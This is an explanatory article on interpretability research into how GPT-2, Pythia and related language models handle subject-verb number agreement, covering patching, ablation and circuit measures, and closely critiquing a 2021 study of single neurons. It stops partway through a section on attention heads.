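# Subject-verb agreement and syntactic circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia

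## Background: number agreement and how parts of a model are tested

Subject-verb number agreement is the English rule that a present-tense verb takes the singular or plural form that matches its subject, as in *the key is* and *the keys are*. Language models, which learn to predict the next word from large amounts of text, usually follow this rule although nobody writes it into them. Agreement is therefore a convenient test case for studying which parts of a model produce a given grammatical behaviour, and how many parts it takes. Many of the experiments use GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, or Pythia, a family that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023 for this kind of study.

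### The task

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem of number agreement with the sentence "The key to the cabinets is next to the coins". The verb has to match the singular "key", but the noun right before it is the plural "cabinets". A program that matched every verb to the nearest noun would write "are".

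Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, call an intervening noun of the opposite number an *agreement attractor*. The nearest-noun rule fails whenever the last noun is an attractor, but such failures are hard to notice in ordinary text. Linzen and colleagues trained a small network to predict the number of the upcoming verb in Wikipedia sentences, and a version that saw only the nouns got about 95% of cases right. The version that saw every word made errors in only 0.83% of cases overall, but in 6.5% when a plural attractor followed a singular subject and 25% when the attractor was in a relative clause without "that" ("The landmarks this article lists here are ..."). A high score on a sample of real sentences is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned grammar, so researchers mostly build test sentences from templates.

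The templates yield *minimal pairs*, which are pairs of prompts that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". Each prompt stops before the verb, and the experimenter compares the probabilities that the model gives to "is" and "are". Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, count a pair as correct only if the model favours the right form in both prompts. A model that always favours "is" therefore scores zero, whereas it would score 50% if each prompt were counted separately.

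Five kinds of sentence recur in the experiments. The examples come from Finlayson and colleagues, with the subject and its verb in bold.

| Sentence type | Example | Last word before the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The **athlete confuses** | the subject |
| Across adverbs | The **father** openly and deliberately **avoids** | an adverb |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The **mother** behind the cars **approves** | an attractor |
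| Across a relative clause | The **farmer** that the parents love **confuses** | another verb |
| Within a relative clause | The friend that the **lawyers like** | the subject |

The relative clause is the hardest of these to handle, because its verb ("love") agrees with the attractor and so repeats the misleading number.

Finlayson and colleagues (2021) expanded a set of templates made for an earlier study of recurrent networks. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) adapted their data, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used that adaptation as a benchmark. This makes the results easier to compare, but it also means that much of the evidence rests on nearly the same few sentence frames.

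According to Yao and colleagues, any mechanism for agreement must at least register and store the subject's number, carry that information to the position where the model predicts the verb, and favour the matching verb form there. The second step is unnecessary when the subject is the last word of the prompt. A model that used only the current word could learn that "lawyers" comes before "like" more often than before "likes", and it would pass both the simple sentences and those that test agreement within a relative clause. When an adverb separates the subject from the verb, the model must carry information forward, but the nearest-noun rule still gives the right answer. Only sentences with a prepositional phrase or a whole relative clause between the subject and the verb also require the model to pick out the right noun.

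### Residual stream, heads and MLP blocks

GPT-2 and Pythia are both transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits its input into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. Every layer then adds something to the vector at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the *residual stream*, and describe it as a channel through which the layers communicate, since it does no processing of its own. In the notation of Arora and colleagues, the stream after layer *i* is

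r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is what the attention heads of the layer add and m(i) is what its MLP block adds.

An *attention head* moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, reads a small part of the residual stream at each of them, combines what it read using the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Only attention can move information between positions in a transformer, so in "The key to the cabinets", some head working at "cabinets" or at a token between the two nouns has to put weight on "key" and copy its grammatical number.

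An *MLP block* (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream at that position by an input matrix to get a longer list of values, applies a nonlinear function to each value, and multiplies the result by an output matrix to return to the width of the stream. In GPT-2, each layer's MLP block comes after the attention heads, so its input includes their output. In Pythia, the heads and the MLP block run in parallel, so information about grammatical number that a head adds in one layer reaches an MLP block only in the next layer.

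At the last position, the model converts the final residual stream into a score, or *logit*, for every word in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The difference between two words' log probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so studies measure the same thing whichever difference they report.

Researchers use the word "neuron" for two different objects. Finlayson and colleagues use it for the entries of a layer's output vector. There are 768 per layer in GPT-2 Small, matching the width of the residual stream. Marks and colleagues use it for any single axis of one of the model's internal vectors, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. Both are *output coordinates*. Yao and colleagues use it for the hidden values inside an MLP block, after the nonlinearity and before the output matrix. These are *MLP activations*, and there are typically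 four times as many of them as output coordinates.

The distinction matters for any claim about how many neurons a behaviour needs. Suppose a model stores number in the first of two output coordinates, as +1 for singular and −1 for plural. If we rotate the two axes by 45 degrees, and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to them to match, the model computes exactly what it did before. But each coordinate now carries the signal at about 0.7 of its original size, so a count of "number neurons" rises from one to two. Elhage and colleagues therefore say that the residual stream has no *privileged basis*. MLP activations do have one, because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately, so a rotation would change the result.

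The contrast is less clear in practice than in theory. Anthropic's *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* reports that individual coordinates of the stream are special in trained models, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates separately for each coordinate. Output coordinates are therefore not quite arbitrary. Even so, there is less reason to expect any one of them to represent a single thing.

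### The models

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) gives the dimensions of the Pythia models, and Finlayson and colleagues give those of GPT-2. The number in a Pythia model's name is its parameter count. GPT-2 ranges from 124 million parameters (Small) to 1.5 billion (XL), and DistilGPT-2 is a smaller model distilled from GPT-2.

| Model | Layers | Width of residual stream | Heads per layer |
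|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 6 | 768 | 12 |
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 768 | 12 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 1,024 | 16 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 1,280 | 20 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 1,600 | 25 |
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 512 | 8 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 768 | 12 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 2,048 | 8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 |
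| Pythia-12B | 36 | 5,120 | 40 |

Pythia-1B has 128 attention heads and, at every token position, 131,072 MLP activations (8,192 per layer).

All of these models are tiny next to the commercial systems of 2026, but researchers keep using them because anyone can download the weights, change an activation and see what happens. Biderman and colleagues trained every size of Pythia on the same public text in the same order, and published 154 snapshots (*checkpoints*) of each model, from before the first training step to the end. GPT-2 comes with only one. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention heads come to specialise, chose Pythia for its checkpoints and range of sizes. It found that Pythia-410M did nearly as well as the 12B model at telling apart the senses of ambiguous words.

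The alternative is to build a toy model small enough to analyze completely. Elhage and colleagues did this with transformers of at most two layers and no MLP blocks, and they call the omission a major weakness of their work. It would be a serious weakness here, because much of the agreement research looks for MLP neurons. A toy model also cannot show how a network trained on ordinary text learned to handle the grammar in that text. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of GPT-2 Small, compares such models to the model organisms of biology, where researchers study one species closely in the hope that much of what they find will hold for others. Whether a finding holds for another model has to be checked each time.

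### Why reading the activations was not enough

*Probing* is an older way to look for number inside a network. The researcher records the network's activations on many sentences and trains a separate classifier, the probe, to predict from those activations whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. As Finlayson and colleagues point out, the probe may also have learned the task by itself.

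Work on LSTMs shows how this can mislead. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running memory. It was the usual architecture for language models before transformers. In 2016, Linzen and colleagues found that an LSTM trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the harder agreement sentences. Later work overturned this finding. According to the review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), Gulordava and colleagues showed in 2018 that such LSTMs reach high accuracy in four languages, although they still had trouble with nested sentences such as "The farmer that the parents love swims".

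In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) then set each of the 1,300 units in Gulordava's English model to zero, one at a time, and tested agreement again. Two units had especially large effects. Without unit 776, accuracy on plural subjects followed by a singular attractor ("the boys near the car") fell from 92% to 48%, about chance. Without unit 988, accuracy on singular subjects with a plural attractor fell from 87% to 54%. Removing either unit made little difference when the verb came right after the subject or after a short adverb such as "probably". When the longer phrase "openly and deliberately" came between subject and verb, accuracy fell even though there was no intervening noun, from about 99% to 79% on plural subjects without unit 776 and to 82% on singular subjects without unit 988.

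They also found ten units whose activity predicts the subject's number very well while the network processes the subject, but which switch to the number of the next noun when it appears. Testing a probe only on sentences with a single noun would have made these look like units that keep track of the subject's number. Sentences with an attractor are needed to reveal the switch, and it took ablations to show which units the network relies on for the hard sentences.

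Another unit, number 1150, stayed active from the subject to its verb. Its unusually strong connections to the two number units made them keep what they had stored. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) likewise says that it controls when the number units store and release information. A transformer has less need for this because a head can attend directly to the subject. Researchers therefore had no particular reason to expect number units of this kind in GPT-2, and had to run the interventions again.

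### Patching and ablation

*Patching* replaces a component's activation with the value it takes on another prompt. In the procedure that *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes, researchers run the model on a source prompt and save its activations. They then run it on a second prompt, the base, while overwriting the chosen activation with the saved one, and measure how much the output changes. If the source prompt has "keys" where the base has "key", the prompts differ only in number, so any change the patch causes must come from that difference.

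To put a figure on this one needs a score for the model's verb preference. A natural choice is

m(x) = log p(is | x) − log p(are | x)

Imagine a model that scores +3 on "The key to the cabinet" and −3 on "The keys to the cabinet". (The numbers in this and the following examples are invented. A score of +3 makes "is" about twenty times as probable as "are".) Now patch the output of one attention head from the plural run into the singular run, and say the score drops to +1. The *indirect effect* of the head is the change:

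IE = m(base, with the head patched) − m(base) = 1 − 3 = −2

Marks and colleagues subtract the log probabilities in the opposite order, so a part that carries grammatical number gets a positive effect. Finlayson and colleagues use ratios of probabilities instead of differences of log probabilities.

One run per component is affordable for 128 heads. For 131,072 MLP activations at each position it is slow, and so researchers often estimate the effect from the slope of the score, a shortcut called *attribution patching*:

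IE ≈ (slope of m with respect to the activation) × (source value − base value)

If the score falls by 0.5 for each unit increase in an activation, and the activation is 4 units higher in the plural run, the estimated effect is −2. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to compute this estimate for every activation. The estimate is a linear approximation, however, and Marks and colleagues found that it underestimates the effects in the earliest layers of Pythia-70M.

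*Ablation* removes a component's information without putting other information in its place. *Zero ablation*, the crude version, sets the activation to zero, as Lakretz and colleagues did. *Mean ablation* sets it to its average over a dataset. If an MLP activation is 2 on singular prompts and 6 on plural ones, mean ablation fixes it at 4, so later parts of the model can't use it to distinguish the two. Zero ablation would instead set it to a value that neither kind of prompt produces. Wang and colleagues prefer mean ablation because later parts of the model may depend on an activation's usual level, and zero ablation gave them noisy results.

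### Four measures

A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components that researchers claim is responsible for some behaviour. Arora and colleagues count the same unit at two token positions as two separate members, which is worth knowing when one compares the sizes of circuits. To score a circuit C, let m(M) be the average score of the full model, m(C) the score when everything outside the circuit is mean-ablated, and m(∅) the score when everything is. *Faithfulness* is then

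[m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Suppose the full model scores 3 on singular prompts, the model with everything ablated still leans towards "is" by 0.5, and the circuit alone scores 2.5. Faithfulness is 2 / 2.5, or 0.8. *Completeness* uses the same fraction, but with the circuit itself ablated and the rest of the model left alone:

[m(M without C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

If the score without the circuit is 0.75, completeness is 0.25 / 2.5, or 0.1. Lower completeness is better, despite the name, and a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

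Faithfulness and completeness detect different problems. Suppose a model has two heads that each carry the subject's number to the verb, and either one alone is enough. A circuit with only one of these heads would have a faithfulness near 1 and look finished. Its completeness would also be near 1, because the other head still carries the number when this one is removed, and that high value would show that the circuit had left something out.

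Wang and colleagues set a stricter standard of completeness when they introduced the term. For *every* subset K of the circuit, removing K from the circuit and removing K from the full model should leave nearly the same score. The fraction above tests only one choice of K, the whole circuit. Their circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 Small, for a task in which the model must work out which of two people receives a gift, reached 87% of the full model's score of 3.56. It looked complete when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, but a deliberate search found subsets whose removal left the circuit's score and the model's score as much as 3.09 apart.

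Yao and colleagues use another pair of measures, which also work for a single head or neuron, where "everything outside the circuit" would be most of the model. Write G for the average score over many minimal pairs. *Necessity* is the share of the base preference that disappears under mean ablation:

(G on base − G with C averaged) / (G on base)

*Sufficiency* is how far patching C moves the model towards the answer for the other prompt, as a share of the distance covered when one changes the subject itself:

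(G on base − G with C patched) / (G on base − G on source)

In the example with scores of +3 and −3, patching the head lowered the score to +1, so its sufficiency is 2 / 6, or about 0.33. This is the indirect effect divided by the size of the full swap, with the sign reversed. If averaging the same head leaves a score of +2, its necessity is 1 / 3, also about 0.33. The two figures match in a linear model because the average lies midway between the singular and plural values, so ablation moves the score half as far as patching, and that change is divided by a number half as large. The figures differ when responses are not linear or when other components compensate for the ablated head.

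Other components often make up for the loss of a removed one. Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that copy the right name to the output in their task, and the score fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally do little took over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which such backups restored about 70% of the lost effect. A component can therefore score low on necessity even if it produces most of the behaviour in an undisturbed model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a limit of sufficiency tests. High sufficiency shows that a component is one way to control the behaviour, but a quite different set of components might work as well.

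Researchers also use "necessary" and "sufficient" differently. Heimersheim and Nanda define both by patching between a prompt that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. They call a component sufficient if patching it in restores the behaviour, and necessary if patching it out breaks the behaviour. Their definition of "necessary" doesn't include the mean ablation test that Yao and colleagues require.

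When the sentences come from a template, all of these methods also detect only what differs between the prompts. Suppose a head marks the end of the relative clause in "The farmer that the parents love" in exactly the same way for "farmer" and "farmers". Patching the head would change nothing, because the saved value and the value it overwrites are identical. Replacing its output with an average over sentences from that one template would not change it either. The head's indirect effect would be zero even if agreement depended on it entirely.

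## Single neurons in GPT-2: the 2021 causal mediation study

Lakretz and colleagues had found single units in an LSTM whose removal broke agreement across an attractor. In 2021, Finlayson and colleagues looked for comparable neurons in transformers. They measured the effect of each neuron in five sizes of GPT-2, from DistilGPT-2 to XL, and in two other models, Transformer-XL and XLNet. They concluded from two patterns in these effects that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement, one of which works only when the verb comes right after its subject. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, later found a similar pair of patterns in other models and in five languages, so the patterns are not due to chance. But they are weaker evidence for two mechanisms than they seem, because they probably depend on the token position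 at which the experimenters changed the neurons.

### A method from research on gender bias

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. In the usual example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which has its own effect on their disease. A researcher may want to separate the part of the drug's effect that passes through the aspirin from the rest. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought the method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. There, a change to the prompt corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or an attention head corresponds to the aspirin.

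Vig and colleagues studied gender bias with prompts such as "The nurse said that". In their worked example, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. The *total effect* is the relative increase in the ratio, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93.

Finlayson and colleagues instead changed the subject's number ("author" becomes "authors") and compared two forms of a verb. They drew 300 random prompts for each of the sentence types shown earlier, treating sentences with one adverb and sentences with two as separate types.

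### What the total effect measures

Take a prompt with a singular subject, u(sg), and a verb v. The study measures the ratio

y(u(sg), v) = p(plural form of v | u(sg)) / p(singular form of v | u(sg))

The wrong form is on top, so a y below 1 means that the model prefers the right one. For a prompt with a plural subject the two forms trade places, and y below 1 still means that the model is right. When the experimenter swaps the subject but keeps the ratio the original way up, its new value is 1 / y(u(pl), v). The total effect is therefore

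TE = (y after the swap) / (y before the swap) − 1 = 1 / [y(u(sg), v) × y(u(pl), v)] − 1

A total effect in the thousands is less extreme than it sounds. Suppose y is 0.02 for both subject numbers, so the right form is always 50 times as probable as the wrong one. The swap takes the ratio from 0.02 to 50, and the total effect is 1 / (0.02 × 0.02) − 1 = 2,499. Yao and colleagues, who use differences of log probabilities, would describe the same model as moving from +3.9 to −3.9.

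Because the two ratios are multiplied, any constant leaning towards singular or plural verbs cancels out. If a model had y = 2 on every singular prompt and y = 0.0002 on every plural one, it would prefer the wrong verb for every singular subject, but the product would still be 0.0004 and the total effect still 2,499. Finlayson and colleagues read the total effect as the model's overall preference for the correct form. Strictly, it measures how far the preference moves when the subject changes, and that can be a long way even if the model is wrong half the time.

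The study then averages this quantity over prompts and verbs, which causes a second problem because a single prompt can dominate the mean. Suppose that on nine of ten prompts, y is 0.1 for both grammatical numbers, which gives a total effect of 99. On the tenth, perhaps because its verb is very common after that noun, y is 0.005 for both, which gives 39,999. The mean is about 4,089, and 98% of it comes from the tenth prompt. The earlier model with y = 0.02 everywhere has a lower mean (2,499), although it does much better on the other nine prompts. Averaging logarithms instead reverses the order, because the uneven model's average drops to the equivalent of about 181.

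Because ratios vary a great deal from prompt to prompt, Vig and colleagues divide by the original ratio, and they use the logarithm of the total effect when they correlate it with other statistics. They also repeated their analysis with other measures, such as the distance between the two probability distributions over "he" and "she", and got the same overall results for gender. Finlayson and colleagues report only ratios. Large differences between their averages are probably meaningful, but moderate differences and the ranking of two models are not very reliable.

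### Verb preferences by sentence and by model size

When the verb comes right after its subject, the average total effect in GPT-2 is between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on model size, compared with at most about 225 in the gender study. Finlayson and colleagues expected this gap because training directly rewards a model for predicting the right verb form. Models with random weights have total effects near zero, so the preference for the correct verb form comes from training, not the network's architecture.

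A phrase containing another noun between the subject and verb lowers the total effect. In prepositional phrases, it makes little difference whether that noun is singular or plural, but in relative clauses, the model's preference for the correct verb is stronger when the noun is singular. A mismatch in number between the noun and the subject explains only part of the drop. In GPT-2 Medium, the preference is weaker even when the two match ("The mothers behind the cars"), and weaker still when they differ.

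Adverbs have the opposite effect. With "gently" or "openly and deliberately" between the subject and verb, total effects are higher than with nothing between them, and the two smallest models have the highest of all. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that an adverb signals an upcoming verb, which raises the probability of both forms but that of the correct form more. Their data don't quite show this. On a log scale, the probabilities of both forms rise by visually similar amounts, and the paper points out that equal steps higher up the scale are larger in absolute terms. This is true, but the total effect is built from ratios. If the correct form goes from 0.1% to 1% and the wrong form from 0.001% to 0.01%, the correct form gains far more probability but is still exactly 100 times as likely as the wrong one. For the total effect to rise, the gap between the logarithms must widen, or a few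 prompts must have extreme ratios.

Total effects did not rise steadily with model size. In sentences with an attractor, GPT-2 Medium usually had the highest values, ahead of Large and XL. This is compatible with earlier work that found larger models choose the right verb more often. Accuracy measures how often a model prefers the right verb, whereas the total effect depends on how strong that preference is, and a model can improve on difficult sentences without its preference growing stronger on easy ones. Because a few prompts can shift the averages substantially, it is safest to conclude that the study found no trend with size.

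To look at singular and plural subjects separately, Finlayson and colleagues use the reciprocal of y, which they call the *grammaticality margin*. In GPT-2 Medium, the margin is higher for plural subjects in every type of sentence, whether the attractor is singular or plural. They suggest that plural verbs may be a kind of default for the model, as earlier work had proposed for LSTMs. The difference could also be an effect of word frequency, and these data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The plural form of an English verb is also its infinitive ("to approve"), so "approve" appears in many more places in the training text than "approves". A general bias towards the more common form would raise the margin for plural subjects and lower it for singular ones.

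The gap between singular and plural subjects is largest when a plural noun comes before the subject, as in "The friends that the lawyer likes". The margin is much lower than in a simple sentence when the subject is singular ("lawyer"), and much higher when it is plural ("lawyers"). An earlier noun can therefore affect the choice of verb form even when the subject comes immediately before the verb.

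### The indirect effects of neurons

To find out which neurons are responsible, the study patches them one at a time, with values from the prompt whose subject has the other number. The relative change in y is the *natural indirect effect*, averaged over prompts and verbs:

NIE = average of [(y with the neuron patched) / (y without) − 1]

If y is 0.02 and patching the neuron raises it to 0.03, the indirect effect on that prompt is 0.5. "Natural" means that the neuron is set to a value it has when the model processes some sentence, not an artificial value such as zero.

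The measure is asymmetric because it can't fall below −1 but has no upper limit. A neuron that doubles y on half the prompts and halves it on the other half averages +0.25, even though its effects cancel on a log scale. The asymmetry matters little for neurons with small effects, but it is a reason not to compare the heights of two curves too closely.

Finlayson and colleagues ranked the neurons in each layer (output coordinates, not MLP activations) by their indirect effect and averaged the top 5%, about 51 of the 1,024 in a layer of GPT-2 Medium. Across layers, these averages follow one of two patterns, depending on the sentence. When the verb directly follows its subject, the effects keep growing towards the last layer. When anything separates them, the effects peak at layer 0 and again, more notably, in the upper-middle layers, then fall sharply and reach zero at the last layer. A single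 adverb between subject and verb is enough to produce the second pattern. Averaging over all neurons gives lower values but the same patterns.

The curves have similar shapes in every size of GPT-2, but in larger models the highest effects are smaller and spread over more layers. Finlayson and colleagues infer that small models concentrate their knowledge of agreement in fewer neurons. Width alone may explain some of the difference. A layer of GPT-2 XL has 1,600 output coordinates, compared with 768 in GPT-2 Small. If the same signal were divided over the coordinates in the same way, each would carry about half as much of it in XL. Since nothing in the architecture makes these coordinates natural units, a smaller effect per coordinate is weak evidence that the knowledge itself is more spread out.

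Testing neurons one at a time also doesn't show how many are needed together to produce the total effect. Mueller and colleagues therefore patched neurons in GPT-2 Medium cumulatively on simple sentences, adding 128 at a time and starting with those that had the largest individual effects. It took 17.5% of the model's 25,600 neurons to match the total effect. The effect kept growing until 25% were patched and then fell, which means that many of the remaining neurons have the opposite effect.

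Agreement in GPT-2 does not require 4,480 neurons. In a simple sentence, the subject is the last word of the prompt and the only word that differs, so copying all 1,024 coordinates of any one layer at that word must reproduce the swap exactly. That is just 4% of the total. The procedure needs more because it picks neurons one by one for their individual effects, from all layers at once. Many of its picks are redundant because each layer of a transformer adds to the vector it receives, so the same coordinate often carries much the same information in neighbouring layers.

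### One mechanism or two?

Finlayson and colleagues take the two shapes as a sign that GPT-2 may have distinct mechanisms for short-distance and long-distance agreement, and they cite a similar division that Lakretz and colleagues found in an LSTM. In a transformer, however, the shape of such a curve depends on the token position where the neurons are set, and Finlayson and colleagues don't state which position they used. In the gender study, it was the profession word, which corresponds to the subject here.

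The published curves point to the subject as well. Layer 0 in this study is the word embeddings, before any attention or MLP block has run (its layer numbers for the six-layer DistilGPT-2 go from 0 to 6). At that layer, "The mother behind the cars" and "The mothers behind the cars" have identical vectors everywhere except at the subject, so setting a neuron anywhere else does nothing. In the last layer it is the other way round. Only the vector at the last word is turned into a prediction, and no attention head remains that could bring anything over from an earlier word. For sentences in which something separates subject and verb, the possibilities are these:

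| Where one sets the neurons | Effect at layer 0 | Effect at the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| At the subject | Possible | Exactly zero |
| At the last word | Exactly zero | Possible |
| At every word | Possible | Possible |
| *What the study reports* | *A peak* | *Zero* |

Only the first row can produce both the peak at layer 0 and the zero at the top layer for every separated sentence. It seems fairly safe to infer that Finlayson and colleagues set the neurons at the subject, given their curves and the method they adopted.

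If this explanation is right, much of the contrast between the two shapes would appear even in a model with a single mechanism. In "The athlete", the model predicts the verb from the subject's position, so the neurons there keep their influence up to the last layer, where they feed directly into the scores of the two verb forms. When an adverb follows the subject, the model predicts the verb from a later position, and the neurons at the subject matter only until an attention head has copied the subject's number forward. This would also explain why a single adverb has as much effect as a whole relative clause. In the LSTM, by contrast, removing a number unit made little difference after one short adverb.

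GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activations at "father" are the same in "The father" as in "The father openly and deliberately". For these sentences, any difference between the two curves must come from the parts of the model that later use those activations, not from how the model registers or stores the subject's number.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, observed this transfer in Gemma 2B, a small model from Google. Their English sentences have a relative clause between subject and verb, and they patched the residual stream at each position separately. Patching the subject position in the early layers strongly shifts the verb towards the patched number. The information then reaches the last word mainly through attention in layer 13, and from that layer on, patching matters at the last word instead. Gemma belongs to a different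 model family, so this doesn't prove that GPT-2 moves number information in the same way, but it shows that the same process gives different curves at different positions.

Position forces the effects to zero at the top, but it doesn't predict a second peak in the upper-middle layers. Vig and colleagues found a somewhat similar pattern for gender in the same GPT-2 models, with the strongest effects in the word embeddings and the first layer and a small rise in the middle layers. Their prompts never end on the profession word, so the gender information also has to travel from an earlier word. This suggests that a curve of roughly this kind may be common whenever information has to travel that way, whatever the information is about.

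Two other models provide further checks, with different results. Transformer-XL predicts the next word in the same way as GPT-2 and has the same two curve shapes. In XLNet, all of the curves look alike and approach zero in the final layer, even for simple sentences. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that XLNet may not have developed separate mechanisms because it learns to predict words in many different orders. The way XLNet makes predictions could also explain the result. In its standard design, it predicts a word from an extra vector at the missing word's position, rather than from the vector of the word before it. If Finlayson and colleagues ran it that way, the subject is never the predicting position, even in "The athlete", so the neurons there must lose their influence in the final layer in every sentence. Their paper mentions only that XLNet masks attention differently and processes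 the test sentences from left to right, so it is unclear whether this explanation applies.

BERT's results are harder to explain by position alone. Mueller and colleagues found two distinct patterns in BERT and in its French, German, Dutch and Finnish relatives. BERT is a *masked* language model, which fills in a blank and can use the words on both sides of it. It makes its prediction at the blank, so here too the subject is never the predicting position. Based on position alone, BERT should therefore have one pattern, as XLNet does.

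One possible explanation is that a masked model, unlike GPT-2, lets later words influence what it computes at the subject, so the subject's neurons may behave differently when a phrase follows. Another is that Mueller and colleagues left out the sentences with adverbs. Every sentence in their data that has words between the subject and the verb therefore has a second noun there, and the model's response to that noun could change the curve. Neither explanation has direct evidence, so the BERT result is still the best reason to think that the two shapes reflect more than position.

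Mueller and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the short-distance pattern reflects only familiar word pairs. They identified the 30 neurons that matter most for pairs such as "coaxial cable" and "police officer" and compared them with the top 30 for agreement, in multilingual BERT and in XGLM, a multilingual model that processes text from left to right. The two sets had almost no neurons in common. The top neurons for simple sentences did overlap with those for sentences with an attractor, which is hard to reconcile with two entirely separate mechanisms. Mueller and colleagues leave open whether agreement uses two mechanisms or one whose output the model applies differently depending on the sentence.

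Researchers could decide between these for GPT-2 by setting the neurons at the *last* word in sentences with a gap, then comparing the top-layer neurons that matter there with those that matter in simple sentences. If they are the same, the model has one way of turning number into a verb form, plus a step that carries the number to the last word, which simple sentences don't need. The 2021 curves are compatible with this explanation and don't require anything more.

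### Neurons shared between sentence types

Two sentence types can have similar curves but rely on different neurons, so Finlayson and colleagues took the top 5% of neurons in each layer for each sentence type and counted how many each pair of types shared. By chance, two such lists would share about 5% of their members.

They then compared these overlaps with the grammatical similarity of the sentence types. They described each type by seven features, such as whether it contains a relative clause, whether it has adverbs and how many tokens separate subject and verb, and scored each pair of types from 0 to 100 by how well their features matched. In GPT-2 Medium, the overlaps were closest to these scores at layer 21 of 24, where the differences over all pairs added up to 443. The totals for the best layers of Transformer-XL (15 of 18) and XLNet (8 of 12) were 510 and 486. They concluded that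 models rely on similar sets of neurons for sentences with similar structure, in line with human intuitions, although nobody had taught the models any grammar.

The match partly reflects choices Finlayson and colleagues made. The "human intuitions" come from a formula, not from the judgements of human subjects. In a first version, sentences like "The friend that the lawyers like" scored as very similar to sentences with an attractor between subject and verb, so they doubled the weight of distance to get more human-like scores. They also report layer 21 because it fits best. In DistilGPT-2, where they give the figure for every layer, the difference falls from 677 at layer 0 to 565 at layer 2, rises to 627 at layer 4, and falls to its lowest value, 510, at layer 5. Layer 5 therefore fits best by a moderate margin.

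In the last layer of DistilGPT-2, the difference jumps to 1,301 because the overlap drops to almost nothing. The overlap drops in the same way in the other sizes of GPT-2 and in Transformer-XL. This may be an artifact of the method, since it would be odd for a model to share neurons between sentence types in every layer but the last. If the experimenters set the neurons at the subject, every neuron in the last layer has an effect of exactly zero in sentences with a gap between subject and verb. The "top 5%" is then an arbitrary choice among tied neurons, and its overlap with any other list is meaningless.

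The same reading resolves a tension that Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge between two of their XLNet results. XLNet's curves all look alike, which suggested a single mechanism, and a single mechanism should use the same neurons for every sentence. But neuron overlap was lower in XLNet than in the other models, and it was higher between sentences with similar structure. If the curves look alike only because XLNet never predicts the verb from the subject, they aren't evidence for a single mechanism.

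Some neurons do seem to be shared between sentence types. Mueller and colleagues found clear overlap between the top neurons for different sentence types in multilingual BERT and XGLM, and almost none in a version of multilingual BERT with random weights. They also replaced the nouns and verbs with shorter, more common ones ("cats" and "see" for "managers" and "observe"). If the top neurons tracked only agreement, the lists for the two vocabularies should have been nearly identical. The lists overlapped considerably, but less than that, so some of the neurons seem to respond to particular words.

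### Why the attention heads came out blank

Finlayson and colleagues found no consistent effects from the heads in GPT-2 Small, even though some heads must carry the subject's number forward in sentences with a gap and should therefore have had clear effects. Most of the positive and negative effects came from the upper-middle layers, and they added up to roughly zero. Head 11 of layer 11 was the most consistently helpful, but its effect was small. Head 9 of layer 10 had a negative effect in most of the sentences with a gap. Finlayson and colleagues thought the effects might be noise.

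The likely cause is what they replaced. Researchers call the vector that a head reads at a position the *value*. The head's output at position t is

output(t) = sum over j of weight(t, j) × value(j)

Vig and colleagues replace only the attention weights and leave the values unchanged. Finlayson and colleagues don't specify their procedure for attention heads, but they probably did the same, since they follow Vig and colleagues and discuss the results in terms of attention weights.

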